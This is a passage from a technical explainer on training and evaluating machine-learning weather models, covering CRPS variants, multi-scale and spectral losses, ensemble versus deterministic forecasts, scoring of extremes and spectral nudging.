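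Suppose a 10 mm storm is equally likely to hit either of two cells. A blurred forecast of 5 mm in each has a CRPS of 5 mm per cell. A sharp guess scores 0 or 10, so it also averages 5. An ensemble can instead have two members, one with the storm in the first cell and one with it in the second. In each cell one member is right and the other is off by 10, so the first term is 5. Subtracting the second term, 2.5, leaves a CRPS of 2.5 mm wherever the storm falls. Blurring the members raises the CRPS by 0.5 mm for every millimetre that each member moves into its other cell, because the members become more alike without getting closer to the truth on average.

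The standard CRPS formula underestimates the spread of a small ensemble because its M² pairs include each member paired with itself, at a distance of zero. This matters in training, where developers often use only two members to limit computation. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution, the expected two-member CRPS is lowest when the spread is only 38% of what it should be. The fair CRPS corrects this by leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². Its expected value is lowest at the right spread for any ensemble of two or more members.

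With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the truth lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer one. A network can't guarantee a score of zero by placing its members far apart on opposite sides of the truth, because each member gets its own random numbers, and members that scatter too widely often land on the same side.

With the fair version, if one of two members equals the truth, the other can take any value without affecting the score. ECMWF therefore trains on an almost fair CRPS, which is 95% fair and 5% standard. With two members, this adds 1.25% of the distance between them to the score, which is enough to pull a stray member back. It also slightly reduces the spread, to about 95% of the right value in the bell-curve case.

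### Right in each cell, wrong on the map

CRPS scores each cell separately, so it doesn't measure whether a member's values can occur together. If the two members were instead (10, 10) and (0, 0), each cell would still have one member with 10 mm and one with none, and the CRPS would still be 2.5. But neither member is possible, since exactly one cell will get the storm. Someone using these members to forecast a river that drains both cells would prepare for either 20 mm or nothing, when the total is certain to be 10 mm.

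The energy score can distinguish the two ensembles. It has the same form as CRPS but treats each whole map as a single point and measures straight-line distances between maps. If the truth is (10, 0), the members of the realistic ensemble are 0 and 14.1 mm away, an average of 7.07 mm, while both members of the impossible ensemble are 10 mm away. The members are 14.1 mm apart in either ensemble, so the spread term subtracts 3.54 mm from both averages, giving scores of 3.54 mm for the realistic ensemble and 6.46 mm for the impossible one.

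A third option is to split each map into a smooth part and a remainder, and compute the CRPS of each. Here the smooth part is the average of the two cells.

| Forecast | CRPS per cell | Energy score | CRPS of the two parts, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blurred forecast, (5, 5) | 5 | 7.07 | 5 |
| One sharp guess | 5 | 7.07 | 5 |
| Members (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 2.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| Members (10, 10) and (0, 0) | 2.5 | 6.46 | 7.5 |

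*Standard scores in mm, averaged over the two possible outcomes.*

The score computed by splitting the map penalizes the impossible ensemble most heavily, and is the only one of the three that ranks that ensemble below a blurred forecast.

The energy score also becomes less sensitive on large maps. When a field has many independent features, the distance between two random maps depends mostly on their total variance and hardly at all on how it is arranged. In a simulation on a 20 by 20 grid, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* found that the energy score could not significantly distinguish fields of the wrong smoothness from correct ones, but could when it was computed over small patches and averaged.

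Pointwise CRPS also imposes the double penalty. In the row of ten cells with the storm in cell 3, the CRPS is 2 mm per cell if every member puts the storm in cell 4, against 1 mm if every member is dry. Splitting the members between cells 4 and 5 lowers it to 1.5 mm, which is still worse than forecasting no storm. The same simulation study describes the average CRPS over grid points as prone to the double penalty. Its test added random errors to the forecast distribution at each point instead of moving a storm, and the CRPS of patch averages was less sensitive to these errors than the pointwise average. However, a score based on patch averages ignores any unrealistic detail that cancels within a patch.

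The double penalty is less harmful when an ensemble is trained with a proper score. The score may penalize a near miss heavily on a given day, but over many days the ensemble with the right probabilities still has the lowest average score. So ensemble training, like AMSE, removes the reward for blurring without giving credit for near misses.

### Keeping members realistic

Pointwise CRPS can't rule out impossible maps, so something else has to, and one option is to limit how the members can differ. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN), which is trained on the fair CRPS with two members. For each member and each six-hour step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into every layer of the network, in the same way at every location. All the differences between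 members, across about 87 million output values, have to come from those 32 numbers. This makes it hard for the network to add independent noise to each cell, and easier for it to shift or strengthen whole weather systems. To represent the model's own imperfections as well, DeepMind trains four separate networks and takes a quarter of the members from each.

Alet and colleagues found that FGN's members had realistic spatial structure in most of their tests, although the loss has no term for it. This result depends on the architecture. Other models trained on pointwise CRPS have produced too much fine detail, whereas training on MSE produces too little. An ensemble's members need to differ in each cell, and speckle is an easy way to produce those differences.

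ECMWF's ensemble model, AIFS-CRPS, had this problem. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score*, addressed it by splitting the map, as in the last column of the table. They smoothed each field with a bell-shaped filter whose standard deviation was eight grid spacings, subtracted the result from the original to get the fine detail, and added the almost fair CRPS of the two parts with equal weight.

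They first used sine waves to show why this should help. The truth was a wave in a random position, and the eight ensemble members were waves of the same height, also in random positions but possibly with a different wavelength. Pointwise CRPS was the same for every wavelength, because a randomly positioned wave has the same distribution of values at any given point whatever its wavelength. A three-scale version of the loss was lowest at the correct wavelength.

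In the weather model, they applied the new loss only after the first stage of training, 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps. They compared eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019 with those of a model trained on pointwise CRPS throughout. The two models had nearly identical skill. The pointwise model had more small-scale variation than ERA5, visible as wobbly contour lines in 500 hPa geopotential, and the two-scale loss removed much of this excess. Some mismatch remained at the finest scales. The new loss required only slightly more computation, and the operational AIFS ensemble now uses this kind of loss.

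Other models add a term computed on spherical harmonics. The term in NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 compares only the strength of the waves, and the pointwise CRPS accounts for their positions. The stochastic version of NeuralGCM applies the energy score to each complex coefficient up to wavenumber 80, which covers both strength and position.

McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, extend the NeuralGCM approach to all wavenumbers. Their model, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, simulates weather and climate on a 1° grid. Its loss is 90% fair CRPS and 10% spectral energy score. They also trained a version on CRPS alone, which gives the clearest evidence of what the spectral term does:

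| | CRPS and spectral term | CRPS alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ten-year average temperature near the ground | 0.20 K | 0.94 K |
| Error in ten-year average precipitation | 0.34 mm/day | 0.65 mm/day |
| Ensemble spread divided by error of the ensemble mean, day 5 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.93 |

The last row should be 1. Without the spectral term, the members had too much fine-scale noise, which spread to all variables as the model ran on its own output. The members still differed too little from one another relative to the size of their errors. Fine-scale noise therefore does not replace real uncertainty about where weather systems will go.

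The full model, trained as an ensemble, also keeps more fine detail than its deterministic predecessor, which was trained on MSE. The predecessor kept 36% of the true variance of six-hourly precipitation at wavenumbers 100 to 179. The new model keeps 94% in its six-hourly version and 86% of the variance of daily precipitation in its main version. The architecture changed too, so the loss may not explain the entire gain. The ensemble is reliable only for weather. Its year-to-year variations in global temperature are too small, and the observed values often fall outside its range.

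### Twelve losses on one model

With so many remedies, it is hard to tell which component matters. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained a small, 1° version of AIFS-CRPS with each of twelve losses, first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 48 hours. They then ran forecasts from 84 start dates in 2022 and compared how much the fields had changed at each scale since the start with the changes in ERA5.

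Two of the losses, pointwise CRPS and the energy score of the whole map, did not account for scale and controlled fine detail poorly. The energy score had no apparent advantage, even though it is designed to evaluate whole maps. The other ten losses made the fields more realistic. Some split the map into bands with smoothing filters about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km wide, some scored the differences between neighbouring points, and some added spectral terms.

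The spectral terms at first worked less well than the losses with smoothing filters, but those losses also gave extra weight to the fine scales of geopotential and surface pressure, where those variables have very little variance. With similar weights, the spectral terms produced much the same spectra as the filters. Lang and colleagues conclude that the weights on scales and variables can matter at least as much as the method of making a loss scale-aware. The weights in the twelve-loss comparison were order-of-magnitude estimates, so tuning them might change which loss performs best.

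A separate test with a larger model compared forecast skill under three losses: pointwise CRPS, the energy score of the whole map, and an energy score computed over each point's 16 nearest neighbours. The third loss also included a small share of the whole-map score, because a purely local score doesn't penalize errors in how distant places vary together. The three losses did equally well outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version was slightly better and the whole-map version slightly worse. All these results come from coarse grids and short training, and Lang and colleagues expect spatial coherence to be harder to maintain at high resolution.

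### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate whole maps directly. In training, the developers add random noise to the true next state of the weather, and the network learns to remove it, given the preceding states. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Each run starts from different noise, so each produces a different forecast. DeepMind's GenCast works this way, forecasting 12 hours at a time, and was the first machine-learning ensemble to clearly outperform ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

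The network usually learns to remove noise by minimizing squared error, but this doesn't blur the final forecast because the network removes the noise in small steps. In the two-cell example, a network given only noise predicts about 5 mm in each cell. It moves the map only slightly towards that prediction before predicting again. By then the noisy map leans slightly towards one of the cells, and so does the next prediction. After enough steps, only one possibility is left to average over, and the storm is sharp.

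The drawback is that GenCast takes a lot of computation to run, because every forecast step needs many passes through the network for each member, while FGN needs only one. Alet and colleagues report that FGN produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, although its networks are about three times as large and it takes twice as many forecast steps. Using a single pass also makes it practical to train over a rollout. This kind of training adds smoothing to deterministic models, but in principle it does not do so with a proper ensemble score, because the best ensemble at day 3 still matches the range of possible weather at day 3.

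### The error of one map

These approaches produce different forecasts, whose mean squared errors (MSE) fall in a fixed order. Suppose that at one spatial scale the truth has variance 1 and the conditional mean has correlation r with the truth. The conditional mean has the lowest MSE, 1 − r². The best forecast under AMSE is the conditional mean rescaled to variance 1, and its MSE is 2(1 − r). A random member of a perfect ensemble has the highest MSE, 2(1 − r²), which is twice that of the conditional mean.

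| r | Conditional mean | Best forecast under AMSE | Random member | Mean of 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.02 |

Where the weather is fairly predictable, the AMSE forecast has only slightly higher squared error than the conditional mean and close to half that of a random ensemble member. It is therefore a better choice than a random member for a user who wants a single sharp map. This advantage shrinks as r falls and vanishes when nothing is predictable.

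Averaging the members of an ensemble reduces the error. The mean of 50 members is almost as accurate as the conditional mean, but it is also almost as blurred. Users can therefore get sharpness from the individual members and low error from the mean, but not both from the same map.

The formula predicts that a single member of a nine-member ensemble will have an RMSE √(2/(1 + 1/9)), or 1.34, times that of the ensemble mean. In the model of McGibbon and colleagues, the measured ratio at day 5 was within 1% of this. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, a single member had an RMSE of 63 m, compared with 40 m for the model's deterministic predecessor. The nine-member mean of the six-hourly version had an RMSE of 37.5 m, lower than the predecessor's.

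### Costs and uses

Training an ensemble model can take only a little more computing than training a deterministic one. McGibbon and colleagues trained their main model in 193 GPU-hours and a deterministic version of it in 162, a difference of 19%. The gap was wider in *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026). Its deterministic model, on a 1.5° grid, took less than 3.5 days to train on one A100 GPU, and further training on CRPS to turn it into an ensemble model brought the total to just under 8 days. ArchesWeatherGen, an efficient diffusion model, took more than 20 days. A larger ensemble version of Otter took about 30 days and had a CRPS over 2% better than GenCast's, using about a tenth of GenCast's computing or less.

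Training takes much more computing at the quarter-degree resolution of the leading global models. Each of FGN's four networks took 490 days of computing on Google's TPU chips, while fine-tuning an existing GraphCast on AMSE took 26 GPU-days. The chips differ, and the GraphCast figure leaves out its original training, but a weather service that already has a deterministic model can sharpen it with far less computing than it would need to train an ensemble like FGN from scratch. Starting from a deterministic model, as Otter did, may also reduce the computing needed for an ensemble, though nobody has shown that the same ratio of computing holds on a fine grid.

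The computing time needed grows with the number of members. One 15-day FGN forecast takes just under a minute on one TPU, so 50 members take about 50 minutes on a single chip and 1,000 members take nearly 17 hours. The members don't depend on one another, so a centre with enough chips can run them all at once.

The main benefit of an ensemble is that it gives probabilities. In the two-cell example, the realistic ensemble gives each cell a 50% chance of 10 mm, no chance that both get rain, and a total that is certain to be 10 mm. A deterministic forecast, however sharp, can't provide these probabilities by itself, but it suits tasks that need one plausible state of the atmosphere, such as steering a physics-based model or supplying boundary conditions for a regional one.

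Forecasting rare events requires large ensembles. If protecting a building costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, the owner should act whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.1%. A 50-member ensemble can't show such a small chance, because its smallest nonzero probability is 2%. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues calculated how much money users would save by acting on forecasts of hurricane-force winds. For users with this ratio of cost to damage, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead saved more than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

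### One problem or two?

Subich and colleagues treat sharpness and uncertainty as separate problems. In their view, changing the loss function is enough to make a deterministic model sharp, and people can then run that model as an ensemble. Forecasting centres have long done this with physics-based models, by starting a sharp model from slightly different states. The fine-tuned GraphCast, run as a lagged ensemble, had more spread than the original, which had too little.

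Alet and colleagues at DeepMind argue that probabilistic training avoids the smoothing that deterministic objectives such as MSE cause. McGibbon and colleagues reason likewise that smoothing doesn't help a network lower its loss when the loss rewards samples distributed like the data. If each ensemble member is a possible state of the weather, forecasters can get accuracy from the ensemble mean and sharpness from the members, without trading one for the other. In the ten-model survey, the three models trained for ensembles or random samples kept their fine-scale energy, which is consistent with these arguments.

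The experiments support part of each position. GraphCast became sharp without probabilistic training, so an ensemble loss isn't necessary for sharpness. Pointwise CRPS also isn't sufficient for realistic detail, since AIFS-CRPS and ACE2.5 both produced too much detail until their developers added terms for spatial scale. To that extent, the spectrum is a separate problem that needs its own loss term or a restriction in the architecture.

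But a model trained on AMSE can still blend different possible outcomes into one forecast. When a storm is equally likely in two cells, the forecast that minimizes AMSE puts part of the storm in each, whereas each member of a good ensemble puts a whole storm in one of them. Running a deterministic model from different initial states doesn't fully solve this, because the model still gives one forecast for each state, even when the state on its coarse grid doesn't determine the outcome. Probabilistic training is the more complete solution where resources allow it and the task can use more than one forecast. No published study has yet trained the same network on both AMSE and a scale-aware CRPS to test how much the difference matters in practice.

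### Hurricanes in 2026

DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is the most prominent test of ensemble training in daily use. It is an FGN trained on the fair CRPS. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that this loss fits each point separately and doesn't necessarily constrain how points vary together. They compensate partly with FGN's shared random numbers and partly by having the network also output maps of where a cyclone's centre is likely to be, and of its peak wind, central pressure and size. The targets for these maps come from IBTrACS, the archive of observed storms.

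For storms in 2023 and 2024, the ensemble mean's five-day position forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. Three days ahead, its error in peak wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a high-resolution regional model that the US weather agency built for hurricanes. Averaging doesn't blur the storms, because the program first finds the storm in each member and then averages the positions and wind speeds. Two storms in different places therefore become one full-strength storm between them instead of two faint ones.

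The model has run live since June 2025. When the National Hurricane Center verified forecasts for that year's season, it found that its official track forecasts beat most models, but that the DeepMind ensemble mean was slightly better at short range. For 2026, Google DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members, according to its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

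Its track forecasts have done even better this season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports verification by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The DeepMind forecast had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model and beat the official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. On intensity it roughly matched the official forecasts, and the best results came from HCCA, a weighted combination of several models that corrects their biases. The DeepMind model was also less steady than the human forecasters. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii, its track errors were by far the smallest, but its forecasts at first jumped around from one run to the next.

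The figures cover a limited set of storms, with no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of 2026, Isaias, didn't form until October. Meszaros (2026) reported for NPR in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models initially forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the outset to the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane.

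The loss is not the only reason for WeatherNext Cyclones' performance, especially on intensity. The model takes peak winds from extra outputs trained on observed storms, not from its ordinary wind maps. ECMWF's AIFS ensemble also trains with a form of CRPS, the multi-scale version, but it learns from analyses in which cyclones are too weak. Lowry describes the European AI model's track forecasts in 2025 as comparable to DeepMind's, and its intensity forecasts as worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it applies only to the deterministic version.

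## Choosing a loss and comparing models trained on different ones

A model trained on MSE, a model fine-tuned on AMSE and a member of an ensemble are meant to produce different kinds of forecast, so their ranking can depend on the score used to compare them. The best choice also depends on what the user wants, and some statisticians would say there is nothing wrong with the blurred forecast from the MSE-trained model.

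### Is there anything wrong with MSE?

The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected MSE, so a network trained on MSE learns to forecast something close to that mean. If the user wanted something else, MSE was the wrong loss to choose. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that asking for a single "best" forecast is an incomplete instruction, because forecasters need to know in advance either how they will be scored or which property of the distribution to report, such as its mean, its median or a quantile.

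The score must then fit the property. A score S is consistent for a property t of the distribution of outcomes Y if

expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y) for every other forecast x

whatever that distribution is. In other words, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything but t. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median and the pinball loss for a quantile.

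Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what happens without such a match. One forecaster, the statistician, knows how the values arise and reports the true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
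| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly has the lowest absolute error and the optimist has the lowest relative error, although neither knows anything about the day ahead. Once the statistician learns that forecasts will be scored by absolute error, she can report the median instead of the mean, which lowers her absolute error to 0.86.

A physics-based model is not designed to optimize a particular score. It simulates one possible course of the weather, but comparing models by MSE treats that simulation as a forecast of the mean.

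Subich and colleagues instead want a deterministic forecast to be physically plausible, which they say requires the right amount of variation at each scale. Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. The expected rainfall over a river basin is the sum of the expected rainfall at each point, so a blurred map of means still gives the right total. But wind power grows with the cube of wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s, the mean is 10 m/s, and the power calculated from that mean is only 57% of the expected power. A wind farm could ask for a forecast of mean power instead, but a weather service issues one forecast to thousands of users and can't tailor it to each.

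Rewarding plausibility alone is not enough either, because a weather map from the same date in another year is plausible but useless as a forecast. AMSE therefore also penalizes a lack of coherence, but the forecast that minimizes it can still contain negative rain when a storm is equally likely in two cells.

Gneiting's framework covers AMSE, because it allows the forecast to be a list of numbers, such as a map, and allows any score that the forecaster knows in advance. So he is right that MSE has no mathematical fault, but many users of a single map never wanted the mean, as Subich and colleagues point out.

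### Equal information, unequal scores

Two forecasts can contain the same information and still get very different scores. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated a weather variable and forecast its mean, median and 0.9 quantile. In their simulation, any one of these determines the other two. The RMSE was 7.58 for the mean, 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the quantile. On the pinball loss for the 0.9 quantile, the quantile forecast scored best, with 1.43, against 2.58 for the mean and 3.08 for the median.

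Their remedy is the potential CRPS, which recalibrates every forecast before scoring it. For one model, variable, place and lead time, they collect all pairs of forecast and outcome, about 700 for a year of twice-daily forecasts. Isotonic distributional regression then replaces each forecast value with a probability distribution. The distributions are those with the lowest average CRPS, on the condition that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution, and that average is the potential CRPS.

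Suppose a model forecasts either 10 mm of rain or none, each on half of all days, and is right 80% of the time. Its MSE is 20. A damped version that forecasts 8 mm and 2 mm instead has an MSE of 16. Recalibration turns the higher forecast of either model into an 80% chance of 10 mm and the lower one into a 20% chance, so both models have a potential CRPS of 1.6 mm. Any change to the forecasts that preserves their order leaves this score the same.

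Gneiting and colleagues applied it to forecasts for 2020 on a 1.5° grid. When both models started from ECMWF's analyses, GraphCast beat HRES on surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. So GraphCast's advantage does not come only from damped values at each point.

A lower potential CRPS could still come partly from smoothing across the map, because recalibration can rescale a forecast but can't remove noise from it. Suppose that coarse patterns hold 90% of the variance and are perfectly predictable, while the fine detail is unpredictable. At any point, a sharp forecast has a correlation of 0.90 with the truth, and a forecast without fine detail has a correlation of 0.95. If the values follow a bell curve, the potential CRPS is 0.25 for the sharp forecast and 0.18 for the smooth one, in units of the truth's standard deviation. The score also treats each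 place and variable separately, so it doesn't measure whether the map is realistic.

### Scoring only the extremes

Testing forecasts of extreme weather only on the days when extreme weather happened encourages false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose each day has a 1% chance of 30 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. If a verifier scores only the days with at least 20 mm, the best strategy is to forecast 30 mm every day.

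Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes how forecasters could exploit other selection rules too. If the verifier scores the cases in which either of two competing forecasts reaches 20 mm, one team can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever it expects that to beat its rival's forecast. He proposes scoring every case with a part of the squared error that concerns only values above the threshold. This threshold-weighted squared error is still consistent for the mean. For a threshold t, forecast x and outcome y, it is

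- (x − y)² for a hit
- (y − t)² for a miss
- (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) for a false alarm
- 0 if both values are below the threshold

With a threshold of 35°C, the loss is 1 for forecasting 34°C when the temperature reaches 36°C, and 3 for forecasting 36°C when it reaches 34°C. Ordinary squared error is 4 in both cases. The loss therefore penalises the false alarm more than the miss, which may be the wrong way round for someone who would rather have a false alarm than a missed heatwave.

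*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (October 2026) tests how much these choices matter by comparing HRES with three machine-learning models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. The forecasts ran one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses and were scored against them on a quarter-degree grid. The events were heat, cold and wind that broke the 1979–2017 record for that month and place, over all land except Antarctica.

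The ranking depended on the score:

- When the researchers computed MSE only where a record fell, HRES was generally best for all three kinds of record at every lead time, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst.
- On the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was much worse than all three machine-learning models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.
- On a potential CRPS that counts only values beyond the record, HRES no longer led consistently. Aurora and GraphCast were ahead for cold at medium and long lead times, and Aurora was ahead for heat at day 10.

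Counts of misses and false alarms explain most of these reversals. The last two columns of the table show what share of each model's threshold-weighted squared error comes from misses and what share from false alarms. The rest comes from hits of the wrong size.

| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record | Error from misses | Error from false alarms |
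|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 7% | 86% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 60% | 31% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 28% | 59% |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 58% | 19% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 19% | 65% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 82% | 9% |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 40% | 35% |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 57% | 10% |
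| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 15% | 77% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 68% | 28% |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 59% | 33% |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 82% | 6% |

The machine-learning models forecast far too few records, as expected of forecasts close to the mean. Misses are the largest part of their error, except in GraphCast's heat forecasts. HRES forecasts cold and wind records about as often as they occur, but often in the wrong place or on the wrong day, so false alarms dominate its error. It also forecasts 52% more heat records than occur. Sharpness alone doesn't make a model forecast too many records, so this looks like a real bias in HRES.

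The researchers also split the threshold-weighted squared error into information and miscalibration. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, although Pangu-Weather's consistently contained the least. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which grew sharply with lead time for HRES. This split, like that of ordinary MSE, counts a sharp forecast of uncertain weather as miscalibrated. HRES's miscalibration therefore reflects the mismatch between the kind of forecast it is designed to produce and the kind squared error rewards, as well as any faults in the model.

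The study covers one year and checks forecasts against data from ECMWF's own system, a choice that slightly favours HRES. It also includes no model trained on AMSE or CRPS, so it doesn't show whether a sharper machine-learning model would predict records at the right rate.

An earlier study from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), scored forecasts for 2020 with the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2026 by scoring only the cases in which a record was broken.

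A forecaster can still use a model that is informative but too cautious. If days with a forecast of 33°C have often exceeded 35°C, the forecaster can issue the 35°C warning when the model predicts 33°C. This recalibration requires enough past cases, and there are few for record temperatures. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration on 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of HRES and Pangu-Weather mostly held. But the scores generally fell further short of their potential at more extreme thresholds, especially at short lead times.

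### Smoothing the sharper model

Before comparing a sharp model with a blurred one on MSE, one can smooth the sharp model's forecasts to minimize their MSE. If a forecast has amplitude ratio s and coherence r at some wavenumber, multiplying its coefficients there by r/s gives the lowest MSE. For a forecast with full amplitude (s = 1), the multiplier is simply the coherence. At a coherence of 0.6, this reduces the error from 0.80 to 0.64, the same error a model trained on MSE would have at that coherence.

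Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022) includes this check. The developers filtered both GraphCast and HRES using multipliers fitted on data from 2017, one for each wavenumber, variable, height and lead time. Filtering rarely changed which model had the lower RMSE, but it generally narrowed the gap. Part of GraphCast's advantage therefore came from better smoothing, though most of its wins did not depend on it.

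A simpler version removes the fine scales from both models' forecasts. *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* (Husain, Separovic and colleagues, 2024) compared GraphCast and GEM, Canada's physics-based model, against weather balloon observations. At full resolution, GraphCast had a clearly lower RMSE through most of the lower and middle atmosphere. Filtering out wavelengths shorter than about 1,000 km from both models reduced this advantage by a factor of two to three. In the middle atmosphere, the reduction was largest in the first three days, so much of GraphCast's early advantage there came from smoothing.

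Even optimal smoothing may not make the comparison fully fair. GraphCast's developers used the same multiplier everywhere, but a network can smooth more where the weather is harder to predict. Suppose the variance at some scale is 1, with half of it in a region that both models predict perfectly and half in a region that neither can predict. The sharp model has an MSE of 1, and the best global multiplier lowers it to 0.75. A network that keeps the first region unchanged and removes all variation at that scale from the second scores 0.5, without predicting the positions of weather systems any better.

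### Sharpening the blurred model

The opposite check is to take a model trained on MSE and multiply its coefficients at each wavenumber so that they have the right power, using multipliers fitted on an earlier year. This re-inflation doesn't require retraining the model, and it raises the MSE and lowers the AMSE. If a model trained on AMSE can't beat the re-inflated one, training on AMSE has no advantage over applying a simple filter.

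No published study appears to have made this comparison. The control models in the GraphCast experiment all remained blurred.

Some indirect evidence suggests that re-inflation would be hard to beat on spectral measures. Re-inflation multiplies all the coefficients at a given wavenumber by the same positive number, which doesn't change the coherence. If two models both have the right power at every scale, their AMSE can differ only because of coherence. When Separovic and colleagues fine-tuned Canada's GEML on AMSE, its coherence matched that of the MSE version until about day 5 and then fell behind at large scales. The MSE version, once re-inflated, should therefore tie with the AMSE version on AMSE at first and beat it later.

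AMSE training could still produce better maps than re-inflation. A network can strengthen a storm without strengthening every other feature of the same size, and it can do this at each step of a rollout, so that the next step starts from a realistic state. Re-inflation also amplifies any mesh pattern or numerical noise in the blurred forecast, by a factor of 20 at a scale where only 5% of the true amplitude remains. A fair test should therefore compare cyclone strength, local wind extremes and rainfall patterns as well as spectra.

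Two recent methods resemble re-inflation but have other aims. *Xaurora* (2026) describes an ensemble model whose members differed too little, especially at large scales. Its developers rescaled each member's departure from the ensemble mean by an amount that depended on scale and lead time. This clearly improved the match between spread and error, but the members kept the same weather systems with different amplitudes. *Enhancing Medium-range Global Weather Forecasting with Spherical Harmonic Test-Time Calibration* (2026) adjusts the spherical harmonic coefficients of finished forecasts, but only at the largest scales, so it doesn't restore missing fine detail.

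### Feeding a forecast into another model

Blurring does its clearest harm when one model's forecast steers another. Husain and colleagues wanted to combine GraphCast's skill at large scales with the detail of GEM. They used spectral nudging, which pulls only the large-scale patterns of one model towards those of another:

nudged value = GEM value + w × (large-scale part of GraphCast value − GEM value)

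GEM runs in 7.5-minute steps. With the 12-hour adjustment time that worked best, w is about 0.01, so each step removes about 1% of the difference. The nudging applies to wind and temperature, but not in the lowest part of the atmosphere or the stratosphere.

If GraphCast has only half the true amplitude at some scale, nudging GEM towards it at that scale pulls GEM's weather systems towards half strength. Husain and colleagues therefore had to find the smallest scale at which GraphCast was reliable enough to use. After excluding fixed seasonal patterns, which blur very little, they found that its effective resolution coarsened to about 1,000 km after one day and 2,500–2,700 km after three to five days. They applied full nudging at scales above 2,750 km and none below 2,250 km.

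The hybrid predicted cyclone tracks better than GEM alone, with little change in intensity, and kept GEM's fine detail. But the cutoff limited the improvement, because in the first five days GraphCast's advantage in coherence extended to shorter wavelengths than the hybrid used. Nudging those wavelengths too would have improved placement but weakened the weather systems. Even with the chosen cutoff, the hybrid lost about 10% of its amplitude at wavelengths of 2,000–4,000 km by day 10.

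Slow nudging also caused blurring. With an adjustment time of 48 hours, the hybrid averaged two forecasts that had the weather systems in different places, which smoothed the result.

Separovic and colleagues used the AMSE version of GEML as the target and moved the cutoff to somewhere between 500 and 1,500 km. They report that the gains at short lead times did not come from smoothing. ECMWF's experimental hybrid, described in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), still uses only wavelengths above 2,000 km.

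The loss can matter above such a cutoff too. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) nudges each member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards a different member of its machine-learning ensemble. It points out that models trained on losses such as MSE have too little spread even at large scales. Nudging an ensemble towards their forecasts would give it too little spread as well.

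### A procedure

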